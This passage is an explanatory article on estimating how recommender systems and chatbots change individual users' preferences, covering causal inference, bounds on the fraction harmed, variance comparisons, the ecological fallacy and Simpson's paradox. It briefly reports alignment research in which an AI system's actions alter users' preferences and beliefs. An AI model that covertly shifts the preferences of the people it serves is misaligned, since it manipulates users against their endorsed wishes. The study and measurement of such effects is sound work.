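# Differences in How Easily People Are Influenced, and the Estimation of Individual Preference Change

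## Changing preferences and the effect of a system on one person

Recommender systems are programs that choose which videos, posts, songs or products a person sees next. Chatbots are programs that answer questions and hold conversations. Both respond to what their users want, and both can change it. For example, someone with no interest in chess may start searching for it after a video app shows them chess clips for a month. Researchers in computer science, economics, psychology and philosophy study such changes under the name preference change. People differ in how much their preferences change. The same feed or chatbot may leave most users' preferences as they were and greatly change those of a few, and an average over all users may not show this. Estimating whose preferences change, and by how much, requires ideas from statistics and the philosophy of preference.

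### Preferences that change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as preferring tea to coffee or a quiet evening to a party. Economists often infer preferences from choices and call these revealed preferences. Preferences that people report in surveys are called stated preferences. Both methods are imperfect. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people choose with limited time and knowledge, and that their answers may be dishonest or depend on the wording of the question.

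Much recommender software treats preferences as fixed. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, give the example of matrix factorisation, a standard method built on a large table of ratings with a row for every user and a column for every item. The software uses the few known ratings to estimate the rest. The table doesn't record when each rating was given, so the method can't represent a change in a user's tastes caused by earlier recommendations.

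The alternative is to treat a preference as a state, rather like the temperature of a room. It has a value now, and its next value depends on the present one and on what comes in. Write $u_t$ for a person's preferences at time $t$, and $c_t$ for the content or conversation that the person receives at that time. A rule $f$ turns these into the preferences at the next moment:

$$u_{t+1} = f(u_t, c_t)$$

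This rule is the person's preference dynamics. The symbol $u_t$ comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), where it stands for a list of numbers that together determine how much a person values any given item. A single number is enough for most of what follows. The paper also treats preferences as only one part of a larger internal state that drives behaviour, so the short formula leaves out the rest of that state.

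A very simple rule comes from Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. It formalises the mere-exposure effect, the tendency of people to like what they meet often. Each time the system shows an item, the preference moves a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma\,(c_t - u_t)$$

Suppose a viewer's liking for chess is 40 on a 100-point scale, chess clips are at 100, and $\gamma$ is 0.01. The first clip raises the viewer's liking to 40.6, and twenty clips raise it to about 51. If $\gamma$ were 0.001, twenty clips would raise it only to about 41. Lankireddy and colleagues use a rule of the same form and call the fraction the user's sensitivity parameter, which corresponds to susceptibility, how far a person shifts for a given amount of influence. They let it shrink over time, reasoning that early experiences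 shape preferences most and established preferences tend to settle.

Besides mere exposure, Curmei and colleagues model two other ways that preferences change. Under operant conditioning, content that turns out better than expected draws the preference towards it, and disappointing content pushes the preference away. Under hedonic adaptation, people drift back to a personal baseline. Their example is Alice, who dislikes sport and whose recommender keeps showing it to her. Under mere exposure she comes to like it. Under operant conditioning the result depends on how low her expectations were, and under hedonic adaptation she ends up disliking sport again whatever the recommender does. The same feed can therefore lead to quite different preferences depending on which rule applies, and nobody can tell which one does just by looking at Alice. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that any of these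 rules fits real recommender data well. Researchers can instead learn the rule from records of past behaviour.

### Two futures of the same person

Say the chess viewer goes from 40 to 51 over a month on the app. It is tempting to call those 11 points the effect of the app. But perhaps a friend was teaching the viewer to play that month, and the viewer would have reached 47 anyway. Then the app contributed 4 points. The individual effect is this difference between how one person turns out with the system and how the same person would have turned out without it:

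$$\Delta = u_T(\text{with}) - u_T(\text{without})$$

Here $T$ is the time of measurement. The starting value does not appear, so the individual effect can still be large for a person whose preferences stay the same for a year, if those preferences would have drifted without the system.

To estimate a system's effect on a person, we have to specify what "without the system" means. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The comparison might be with no app at all, the same app showing posts in date order, or last year's version, and each choice gives a different number. Carroll and colleagues (2022) compare a recommender with one that picks items at random, as an approximation to having no recommender.

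No one can observe both of the futures being compared. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth-grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then sits a test. The school can learn the child's score under only one of the programmes. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) describes this limit as logical and not merely statistical. A better questionnaire or more users would not remove it, because the other future did not happen.

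In daily life people get round the problem all the time. Holland's case is a light switch: flick it, see the light come on, and conclude that the switch did it. The conclusion rests on two assumptions, that the room would otherwise have stayed as it was and that an earlier trial leaves no trace on a later one. For a room with sound wiring, both are reasonable. For a system that may change preferences, the assumption of no trace is the very thing in dispute. Someone who spends a month with a chatbot and then a month without it may enter the second month as a somewhat different person, and comparing the two months will then understate or distort the effect. (If the shift wears off quickly, as hedonic adaptation would have it, the comparison is in better shape.)

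Another way around this problem is to find two people so alike that one can stand in for the other. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the example of identical twins, one treated and one not, assuming that only genetic makeup matters for the outcome. This assumption is hard to believe for preferences, which also depend on friends, schooling and what each twin has watched alone.

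### Why randomisation gives the average

Statisticians mostly responded by studying average effects instead. *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook chapter section, traces this change to Jerzy Neyman, who defined individual effects in 1923 with field trials in mind. In 1935 he wrote that if average yields were identical, it seemed "uninteresting and academic" whether treatments differed in their effect on a single plot. This is sensible for a farmer, whose good and bad plots go into the same harvest, but less obviously so for people, since one user's gain does not make up for another's loss.

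The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a population. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so an investigator can estimate the average outcome with the system from some people, estimate the average outcome without it from others, and subtract. The table shows both outcomes for four invented users, although a real investigator could not observe both for the same person.

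| User | Score without the system | Score with the system | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Ben | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Carl | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Dina | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The average effect is 3. An experimenter randomly picks two of the four people to get the system and records one score for each person. If Ada and Carl get it, their average is 61 against 45 for the others, a difference of 16. If Ada and Dina get it, the difference is −19. Both are far from 3, but there are six ways to choose which two people get the system, and the six differences average exactly 3. Every user is equally likely to be picked, so the errors cancel over the possible splits, and with many thousands of users a single split will usually give a difference close to the true average effect. The errors need not cancel when people choose for themselves whether to use the system. If people who already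 like chess are the ones who download the chess app, comparing them with everybody else mixes the effect of the app with a difference that was there beforehand.

The experiment cannot fill in the last column, because it yields one list of scores from people who had the system and another from people who did not, with no way to tell which score on one list belongs with which on the other. Ada scored 52, but the experiment cannot show whether she would have scored 40 or 52 without the system. Holland accepts that where effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". The average applies to everyone only if the effect is the same for everyone. An investigator can partly check that assumption by estimating the average effect separately in several groups. Different averages would show that the effect varies, but it could still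 vary within the groups if the averages were equal.

Even estimating the average effect requires a condition that *An introduction to Causal Modelling* calls no interference, which means that one person's outcome must not depend on whether other people received the system. This condition is hard to meet on social platforms, because a user without the new feed can still hear about its videos from friends who have it.

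### Preferences, attitudes, beliefs and mood

So far the score has stood for a preference. In real studies it usually stands for something else.

Franklin and colleagues take from philosophy the distinction between a belief, which concerns how the world is, and a preference, which concerns how someone would like it to be. Preferences can depend on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well drop the preference, although she cares about her teeth as much as before. A chatbot that changes one belief can therefore change a preference without changing the person's deeper values. It can also change only the belief, since people often accept a new fact and still want what they wanted before.

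The psychologist Klaus Scherer (2005), in *What are emotions?*, describes attitudes as relatively enduring beliefs and predispositions towards specific objects or persons. They combine a belief, a feeling and a tendency to act. For example, a voter may think a party is competent, feel warmly towards it and be inclined to support it. Unlike an attitude, which has one object, a preference in the strict sense ranks at least two. The distinction is not sharp, since Scherer counts simple liking and disliking as preferences, and Franklin and colleagues propose an even broader definition of preference.

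A mood is a diffuse state, such as gloom or cheerfulness, that may last for hours or days and often has no clear cause. *Theories of Emotion*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes moods as typically not being about anything. Scherer rates moods as changing at medium speed, attitudes slowly and preferences very slowly. A change in someone's mood an hour after they close an app is therefore weak evidence about what they will want next year.

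Formal models do not always separate preferences from beliefs. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state" that an AI system's actions can alter. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give preferences and beliefs separate symbols and let both change together with the state of the world. This makes it possible to ask which of the two changed, but a system can only infer both from behaviour, feedback and language, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge.

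Most available studies measure attitudes, beliefs or mood rather than preferences. The platform experiments that Kanwal and Tran cite recorded expressed emotion, political polarisation and well-being. In 2022 Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Researchers probably favour the other measures partly because they are convenient. People can report their agreement or mood on a questionnaire in a minute, whereas measuring a preference requires them to compare options. Clicks are a poor substitute because they also depend on which options the system showed the user.

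### Standard deviations and a thousand users

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores scatter around their mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from that mean. If scores on a 100-point scale have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 30 and 70. A shift of 2 points is then 0.1 standard deviations. In a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 5, the same shift would be 0.4 standard deviations. The converted figure therefore depends on how much people's scores varied as well as on how far they moved.

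Suppose a system has 1,000 users, and each user's preference between two options is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 means indifference. Twenty users end up 12 points higher than they would have without the system, and the other 980 end up where they would have been anyway. The average effect is 20 × 12 ÷ 1,000, or 0.24 points.

With a standard deviation of 20, that average is 0.012 standard deviations, which most readers of a results table would overlook. For each of the twenty, the shift is 0.6 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 73rd percentile. If another twenty of the 1,000 shifted by 12 points in the opposite direction, the average effect would be zero, even though forty people would want something different from what they would otherwise have wanted. Because of cases like this, *What's the Harm?* (2022) proposes estimating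 the fraction of people whom a change leaves worse off, alongside the average.

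## What an average shift does not reveal

*What's the Harm?* begins with a company that tests a new version of its app by giving it to a random half of its users and leaving the rest on the old one. Half of each group clicks, so the average effect on clicking is zero. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have affected everybody, because half of the users would click only under the old version and the other half only under the new one. The table sorts 100 users in three ways that all fit the result.

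| Type of user | Nobody affected | Half affected | Everybody affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks under both versions | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Clicks under neither | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Clicks only under the old version | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Clicks only under the new version | 0 | 25 | 50 |

In every column, 50 users click under the old version and 50 under the new. Even if the company tested a billion users and knew both click rates almost perfectly, it could not tell which column was correct. The columns differ only in how many of the people who click under one version would also click under the other, and nobody can observe the same person in both futures.

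### The fraction negatively affected

The fraction negatively affected is the share of people whose individual effect is harmful, whatever the average. Suppose an outcome of 1 is good and 0 is bad. Write $Y_0$ for the outcome a person would have without the system and $Y_1$ for the outcome with it. Then

$$\text{FNA} = P(Y_0 = 1,\ Y_1 = 0)$$

If clicking is good, the fraction of people negatively affected is 0%, 25% and 50% in the three columns of the table. Statisticians call a quantity identified if its value could be determined from unlimited data. A randomised experiment identifies the average effect but almost never the fraction negatively affected. The exception is when everyone with the same characteristics has the same outcome under one of the two versions.

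The data do set limits, however. Let $X$ stand for a person's measured characteristics, such as age, and let $m_0(X)$ and $m_1(X)$ be the mean outcomes without and with the system among people who share them. With $E$ for the average over the whole population, the limits are

$$E[\max(m_0(X) - m_1(X),\ 0)] \ \le\ \text{FNA} \ \le\ E[\min(m_0(X),\ 1 - m_1(X))]$$

For the lower bound, suppose 70% of a group would have the good outcome without the system and 60% have it with the system. At least 10% of the group must then have lost the good outcome, and more may have lost it if others gained it. If the share had risen instead, nobody might have lost it, so the group would add zero to the lower bound.

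The upper bound is the smaller of two limits. Only people who would have had the good outcome can lose it, and they are 70% of the group. Everyone who loses it ends up with the bad outcome, which only 40% of the group have. So at most 40% can have lost it. *What's the Harm?* proves that these bounds are the tightest possible, since every value between them fits the data.

### An example with adults and minors

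Suppose the good outcome is that a user keeps a preference they endorse, meaning one they want to have when they think about it, such as a preference for going to bed early over scrolling. In this invented example, 90% of users are adults and 10% are minors.

| Group | Keep it without the system | Keep it with the system | Average effect | Fraction negatively affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 80% | 82% | +2 points | 0 to 18% |
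| Minors | 80% | 62% | −18 points | 18% to 38% |
| All users, age unknown | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 to 20% |
| All users, age known | 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.8% to 20% |

The adults' small gain and the minors' large loss cancel exactly because there are nine adults for every minor. An investigator who doesn't know anyone's age sees 80% in both arms of the experiment and cannot rule out that the system is harmless. Knowing the ages would let the investigator rule this out, because at least 18% of minors, or 1.8% of all users, lost the preference.

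Knowing age raises the lower bound because the adults' gain no longer offsets the minors' loss. It does not change the upper bound because, in both groups, fewer people end up without the preference (18% of adults and 38% of minors) than would have had it to lose (80%). The upper bound is therefore the share of all users who end up without the preference, 20%, whether or not the investigator divides them by age. It would fall if the data revealed a group in which few people had the preference to begin with.

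*What's the Harm?* applies the bounds to a French experiment with unemployed people, who received either standard services or intensive counselling from a public or a private provider. The good outcome was having a job within six months. For a change from standard services to either kind of counselling, or from private to public counselling, the lower bound was zero when the analysis ignored people's characteristics and above zero, even allowing for sampling error, when it included them. So each of these changes would have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found. The result does not identify those people, but the groups with negative average effects are a sensible place to start looking.

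### Narrowing the range with assumptions

The ends of the range for minors correspond to rather odd situations. For 38% of them to lose the preference, the system would also have to instil it in every one of the 20% who would otherwise have lacked it. For only 18% to lose it, the system must not have helped a single minor. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, call such cases extreme, and narrow the range with an assumption about the correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes. The correlation is positive if people who would do well without the system also tend to do well with it. Among people with the same characteristics,

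$$\text{FNA} = m_0(1 - m_1) - \rho\sqrt{m_0(1 - m_0)\,m_1(1 - m_1)}$$

If $\rho$ is zero or more, the fraction can be at most $m_0(1 - m_1)$, which lowers the limit from 38% to 30.4% for minors and from 20% to 16% for all users. Wu and colleagues think that a positive correlation is usually plausible in medicine, because a patient's underlying health affects both outcomes. The correlation is probably positive for many preferences too, since people with settled habits tend to keep them whichever app they use. This assumption could fail for a system that affects people with firm views the most.

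If the correlation among the adults in the example is at most 0.5, the formula also implies that at least 6.7% of them lose the preference, even though the average effect on adults is positive. This result is conditional because no experiment can confirm the figure of 0.5. But anyone who infers from the positive average that no adults were harmed is also making an assumption about the correlation, that it is close to its maximum.

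Economists sometimes make a stronger assumption, called rank invariance, under which each person has the same rank in the population with and without the treatment. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) first bounds the distribution of individual effects of a compulsory repayment schedule and then adds this assumption, which is enough to determine the distribution fully. Under it, the schedule has a positive effect on one of the outcomes for about 90% of borrowers.

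Rank invariance is hard to accept for preference change, because it rules out one person overtaking another. Suppose Ada, from the earlier table of four users, rises from 40 to 60 and overtakes Ben, who stays at 55. Rank invariance would match her 40 with Ben's 55, and his 55 with her 60, giving effects of 15 and 5 when the true ones are 20 and 0. The average effect is still correct at 10, but both individual effects are wrong. In the half-click case, rank invariance implies that nobody was affected, which is the point in question.

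### The worst-affected share and the worst group

The fraction negatively affected counts a tiny harm the same as a severe one. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proposes measuring the average effect on the worst-affected share of the population, such as the 2% or 5% of users with the worst individual effects. Financial analysts use the same measure for investment losses and call it conditional value at risk.

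If the twenty shifts of 12 points in the running example of 1,000 users are unwanted, the worst-affected 2% are exactly those twenty people, and their average shift is 12 points. The worst-affected 5% are fifty people, of whom twenty shift, so their average is 20 × 12 ÷ 50, or 4.8 points. Averaging over all 1,000 users gives the average effect, 0.24 points.

Nobody can line real users up this way, and the same data can be consistent with very different values of the measure. In an example from Kallus, scores follow identical bell curves with and without the treatment, so the average effect is zero. If the two scores are perfectly correlated across people, nobody moves. If the correlation is 0.9, the worst-affected tenth lose 0.78 standard deviations on average, and if it is zero, they lose about 2.5. Even a correlation of 0.9 therefore allows a larger shift than the 0.6 standard deviations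 of the twenty users above.

Kallus proves that if we rank people by the average effect in their subgroup, the average for the worst tenth of that ranking is the mildest possible average for the true worst-affected tenth. In the example with minors, who are a tenth of the users, that figure is a loss of 18 percentage points. The most severe possibility is that everyone in the worst-affected tenth loses the preference. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) extends bounds of this kind to the people who received a treatment and to the losses they bore.

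Kallus uses the French data to consider replacing private counselling with public counselling. On average, the change raised employment by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But the average effect was negative in a group, defined by measured characteristics, that made up 56% of the population. A few losses can make a group's average negative, so this does not mean that 56% of people were harmed. The analysis detected no significant risk when it used only age, dropping out of school, African origin and living in the Paris region. A reassuring result may therefore only mean that the investigator measured too few characteristics.

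A simpler criterion is the worst-group average, which is the average effect in whichever named group fares worst. In the example, it is −18 points, for minors. An experiment identifies it if the investigator records each person's group. It is useful when the investigator has a good guess about who might be harmed. *Beyond ATE* (2025), for example, describes a new interface that makes experienced users more productive but confuses newcomers and drives them away.

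The criterion depends on which groups are listed. If the twenty users who shift by 12 points are spread evenly over all ages, every age group has an average effect of 0.24 points, and no group looks worse than the others. Groups with equal averages can also differ in harm. Wu and colleagues give an example in which both averages are 0.6. One drug saves 80% of the patients in one group and kills the other 20%, and another drug saves 60% of a second group and does nothing to the rest.

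An average near zero can also conceal benefits. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2023) re-examines the effect of microfinance, which means small loans to people whom banks rarely serve. The average effect was not statistically significant, but the effect among those who would otherwise have been poor was significantly positive. (Finding such groups from many characteristics at once usually calls for machine learning.)

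### Comparing the spread of outcomes

An investigator can compare the spread of scores in each arm of an experiment as well as the averages. If the system moved everybody by the same amount, the scores would shift but their spread would stay the same. So, as *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) points out, unequal spreads mean that the effect varies between people. The effect can also vary when the spreads are equal.

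Volkmann (2020), in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, worked out how much the comparison can reveal. In terms of standard deviations (SD), the result is

$$|SD_1 - SD_0| \ \le\ SD_{\text{effect}} \ \le\ SD_1 + SD_0$$

where $SD_0$ and $SD_1$ are the standard deviations of the scores without and with the system. If both are 20 points, the standard deviation of the individual effects can be anything from 0 to 40. Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed*, use this result to correct several research groups who had taken nearly equal spreads as evidence that personalising a treatment would bring little benefit. For a yes-or-no outcome the comparison adds nothing at all, because the share of people with the good outcome already determines the spread.

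The largest application here is *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020), which combined 169 trials covering 58,687 patients. On average, the drugs improved symptoms by about 2 points more than placebo on a standard depression scale, a difference a doctor would hardly notice. The spread of outcomes was almost identical in the drug and placebo groups, with a ratio between 0.98 and 1.02. Even so, the result is compatible with individual effects whose standard deviation is anywhere from 0 to 15.5 points.

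Volkmann and colleagues nevertheless think the drugs' effect is probably close to constant across patients. Large differences in the effect could leave the spread unchanged only if the patients who would improve least on placebo benefited most from the drug. Without such a link, the standard deviation of the effects is at most about 1.5 points. This is a fair argument against widespread large differences, but a weak one against a small minority who benefit far more than other patients. If one patient in a hundred gained 15 points more than everybody else, the standard deviation of the effects would still be just under 1.5.

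The running example has the same problem. In the version where twenty users shift up and another twenty shift down, whatever their scores would have been, the standard deviation of the scores rises only from 20 to 20.14. By the usual bell-curve approximation, an experiment would need nearly 80,000 people in each arm to distinguish so small a difference from chance. Large platforms have enough users for this, but few academic studies have that many participants.

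Comparing spreads is therefore most useful as a warning that the average may hide differences between people. Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, recommend it because reviews that compare only means may miss important effects and subgroups. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) applies it after a search through measured characteristics has found none that the effect varies with. If the spreads still differ, the effect probably varies with something unmeasured.

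LinkedIn has run a similar check on thousands of its own experiments. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, compared the two arms of each experiment using the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. They found that changes with no average effect on a measure such as engagement often made it more or less equal across users, which means that some users were affected. One feature did no harm to other parts of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and the company eventually cancelled it. These experiments measured behaviour on the site, not preferences. The index can also miss individual changes, because it would stay the same if heavy and light users swapped places.

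The same caution applies to comparing the lowest-scoring tenth of each arm. Kallus notes that this comparison does not describe any actual tenth of the population, since the people who score lowest with the system may not be those who would score lowest without it.

### Before-and-after changes

Measuring each person twice does not solve the problem, because part of the change might have happened without the system, as with the chess viewer. Volkmann and colleagues describe the change in a patient's symptoms as the sum of the drug's effect, the placebo effect, spontaneous recovery and regression to the mean. Regression to the mean occurs because chance affects each measurement. Someone who gives unusually extreme answers on one questionnaire will tend to give less extreme ones on the next, even if nothing has happened in between.

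These other parts can be large. In the antidepressant data, patients on placebo improved by about 8.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so some improved a great deal and others hardly at all. Someone who saw only the treated patients might have concluded that the drug worked for some and not for others, when much of the difference between them had nothing to do with the drug.

A control group helps estimate a feed's average effect, but it doesn't identify which people the feed affected. Suppose 30% of the people on a new feed hold stronger political views at the end of a month than at the start, and so do 30% of the people on the old feed. The new feed has no average effect on the chance that someone's views harden. But as in the half-click problem, we can't tell whether the 30% on the new feed would also have hardened their views on the old one. Measuring everyone beforehand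 still helps, because earlier scores make the estimate of the average effect more precise and are often among the best characteristics for narrowing the bounds.

### Why report averages at all?

Averages have several advantages. An experiment identifies them without any assumption about how a person's outcome with the treatment relates to their outcome without it. They are precise because every participant contributes. They are also hard to manipulate, at least once the investigators have fixed the outcome in advance, because a single number leaves little room for picking a favourable result. Saint-Jacques and colleagues add that averages are simple and easy to scale up. If a feature raises the average number of visits by 5%, a site with a million visits can expect 1.05 million. Volkmann and colleagues argue that until someone demonstrates that particular subgroups benefit, the average is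 the best estimate for any individual.

The last argument is true in a limited sense. If nothing distinguishes one user from another, guessing the average for everybody gives the smallest squared error. In the running example, that guess is 0.24 points, which is wrong for all 1,000 users. A doctor choosing a pill for one patient may still have no better guess. But a company deciding whether to release a new feed can expect the rare large shifts to occur, because the feed will affect all of its users at once.

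Another defence is that only the overall distribution of outcomes matters. Kallus cites the economists Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, who hold that a policymaker should choose between policies by comparing the distributions they produce. On this view the three columns of the first table are equally good, because 50 people click in each. Kallus replies that this treats the choice as a lottery for the policymaker, when the concern should be for the individuals. This reply is persuasive for preferences. If a system removes an endorsed preference from one person and creates it in another, the same number of people hold it, but the first person has been changed in a way they would object to.

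An average can be precise without showing how individuals differ. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, and left another 6 million on the usual feed. The random feed reduced exposure to toxic posts by 27% on average. Exposure fell by 49% among users who had been seeing the most toxic posts, but rose from about 10 posts a month to 13 among those who had been seeing the fewest. In a survey of over 8,000 users, average political attitudes were the same in both groups, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

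Kalra takes the results as evidence that users are hard to influence. The average attitude alone is weak support for this, because exposure rose for some people and fell for others, and opposite shifts in attitude would cancel out. Better evidence is that users who saw more toxic posts than they otherwise would have did not share more of them.

Group averages are less precise than the overall average. With 1,000 people in each arm of the adults-and-minors example, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1.8 percentage points for the overall average effect and about 6.3 for the minors alone. The minors' 18-point loss would still be distinguishable from chance, but a 5-point loss would not.

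The overall average can also be manipulated, because it depends on who the users are. If the company in the example signed up more adults until minors were 5% of its users, the average effect would go from zero to a gain of 1 point, even though nothing had improved for any minor. An investigator can manipulate the group averages and the bounds too, by drawing the groups so that no group looks bad or by leaving out characteristics that would raise the lower bound. Fixing the list of groups and characteristics before the experiment limits both problems. The investigator can then report the group averages and the bounds beside the overall average without collecting more data.

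## Errors in reasoning from groups to individuals

An accurate statistic about a group can still mislead about its members. Suppose a regulator learns that more people changed their tastes last year in cities where residents spend longer on a video app. The heavy users in those cities may not be the ones who changed, and someone who cut down might not change back. Inferences from groups to individuals are common in psychology. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) describes a review by Richters of 39 longitudinal studies from leading journals. All of them began with questions about individuals, switched without comment to aggregate statistics, and then discussed the results as facts about individuals.

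### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring how individuals behave from figures that describe only groups. W. S. Robinson demonstrated it in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. Across individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118. Across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of people who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526, and across nine larger regions it was −0.619. Someone who had only the state figures might have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than natives.

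The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where most natives could read. Robinson also gives a formula for how far apart the two correlations can be:

$$r_e = \frac{r - \sqrt{(1-\eta_X^2)(1-\eta_Y^2)}\; r_w}{\eta_X\,\eta_Y}$$

Here $r_e$ is the correlation across areas, $r$ is the correlation across all individuals, and $r_w$ is the average correlation among individuals who live in the same area. The two $\eta$ terms measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by area, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are 0.2, the formula becomes $r_e = 25r - 24r_w$. If $r$ is 0.12 and $r_w$ is 0.15, the correlation across areas is −0.6, so two weak positive correlations that differ by 0.03 can produce a strong negative one.

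Group figures can also exaggerate a real relationship. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate, a legacy of unequal schooling, was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine regions.

The same problem arises with preferences. Suppose that 40% of the people in a district are heavy users of an app and 30% changed some preference last year. The investigator knows only these two percentages.

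| | Changed | Did not change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | ? | ? | 40 |
| Light users | ? | ? | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The share of heavy users who changed could be anywhere from 0%, if all 30 people who changed were light users, to 75%, if all 30 were heavy users. The share of light users who changed could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Even if we knew the exact shares, they would not measure the app's effects.

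### What district totals can still reveal

Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot stand in for correlations between individuals. That is right, but the totals still carry some information. In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis proposed reporting the range of individual behaviour that the totals allow, as in the 0 to 75% above. If $X$ is the share of heavy users in a district and $T$ is the share of residents who changed, the share of heavy users who changed, $\beta_h$, must satisfy

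$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{T-(1-X)}{X}\right) \ \le\ \beta_h \ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{T}{X}\right)$$

The share of a group that changed can be bounded in the same way as the fraction negatively affected. The range is narrow when nearly everyone in the district belongs to the group. If 90% of residents are heavy users and 60% of residents changed, at most 10 of every 60 people who changed can be light users, so between 56% and 67% of heavy users changed. If only 5% of residents are minors and 10% of residents changed, the share of minors who changed can be anything from 0 to 100%. The people of most concern are often a small minority in every district, so the range for them is often wide.

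To get a single number, an investigator has to make an assumption, such as the statistician Leo Goodman's suggestion in the 1950s that each group might behave the same way everywhere. Suppose district A has 40% heavy users and 30% of its residents changed, while district B has 80% heavy users and 50% changed. If heavy users change at one rate in both districts and light users at another, the rates must be 60% for heavy users and 10% for light users. But the totals fit just as well if heavy use makes no difference, and 30% of each group changed in A and 50% of each group in B, perhaps because B's residents are younger.

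The political scientist Gary King combined the bounds with a statistical model in his book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997). Each district's totals confine its two unknown rates to a line. In district A, for example, every 3 points added to the heavy users' rate must take 2 points off the light users' rate. King's method assumes that the true pairs of rates cluster around one centre, in a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 100%. It uses all the lines to estimate the centre, and then estimates where each district lies on its own line. The method allows rates to differ between districts and keeps every estimate within the bounds.

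The method also assumes that districts are independent of each other once the investigator has allowed for their shares of heavy users, and that the rates are unrelated to those shares. Statisticians call the second assumption the absence of aggregation bias. If B's residents change their preferences more often because they are younger, the rates are higher where heavy use is more common, and the investigator will mistake the effect of age for an effect of heavy use. The investigator cannot rule this out from the totals alone. Asking a hundred residents of each district about their use and their preferences would probably settle the matter better than any model.

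### Simpson's paradox

Records on individuals avoid the ecological fallacy, but pooling them can still mislead. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern in a whole population reverses within the groups that make it up. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate it with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84% of men and 78% of women were admitted. Yet women had the higher admission rate in both faculties, 97% to 91% in one and 33% to 20% in the other. Their overall rate was lower because a larger share of women than men applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants.

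The same error has occurred in research on influence. When investigators averaged over all Twitter users, people who had seen many friends post a link seemed less likely to share it, as if repetition put them off. Lerman (2017) explains in *Computational Social Scientist Beware* that the pattern reverses when users are grouped by how many accounts they follow, with more exposures going with more sharing within each group. People who follow many accounts see the same link repeatedly, but they receive so many posts that they respond to few. These invented figures show how the reversal works.

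| | Share the link after one exposure | Share the link after three exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Follow few accounts | 10% of 900 people | 15% of 100 people |
| Follow many accounts | 1% of 100 people | 2% of 900 people |
| Everyone | 9.1% of 1,000 people | 3.3% of 1,000 people |

A company that relied on the bottom row would conclude that repetition is harmless. The separated figures are better evidence, but they do not prove that repetition persuades anyone, because a link that three friends post may be more interesting. They also measure sharing, which is a behaviour rather than a preference.

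Kievit and colleagues argue that the paradox is more common than people tend to think. They cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables showed a full reversal. They also cite experiments in which people missed a reversal even after the experimenters had pointed out every relevant fact.

Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, argues that the choice between separated and combined figures depends on what causes what, which no statistical criterion can settle. If a new feed shifts preferences mainly by keeping people on the app for longer, comparing only people with equal hours of use will remove most of the effect. Separating people by characteristics they had before they used the system, such as age, does not cause this problem. A large randomised experiment also spreads these characteristics evenly over both arms, so the average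 effect is a weighted mean of the subgroup effects and cannot have the opposite sign to all of them.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

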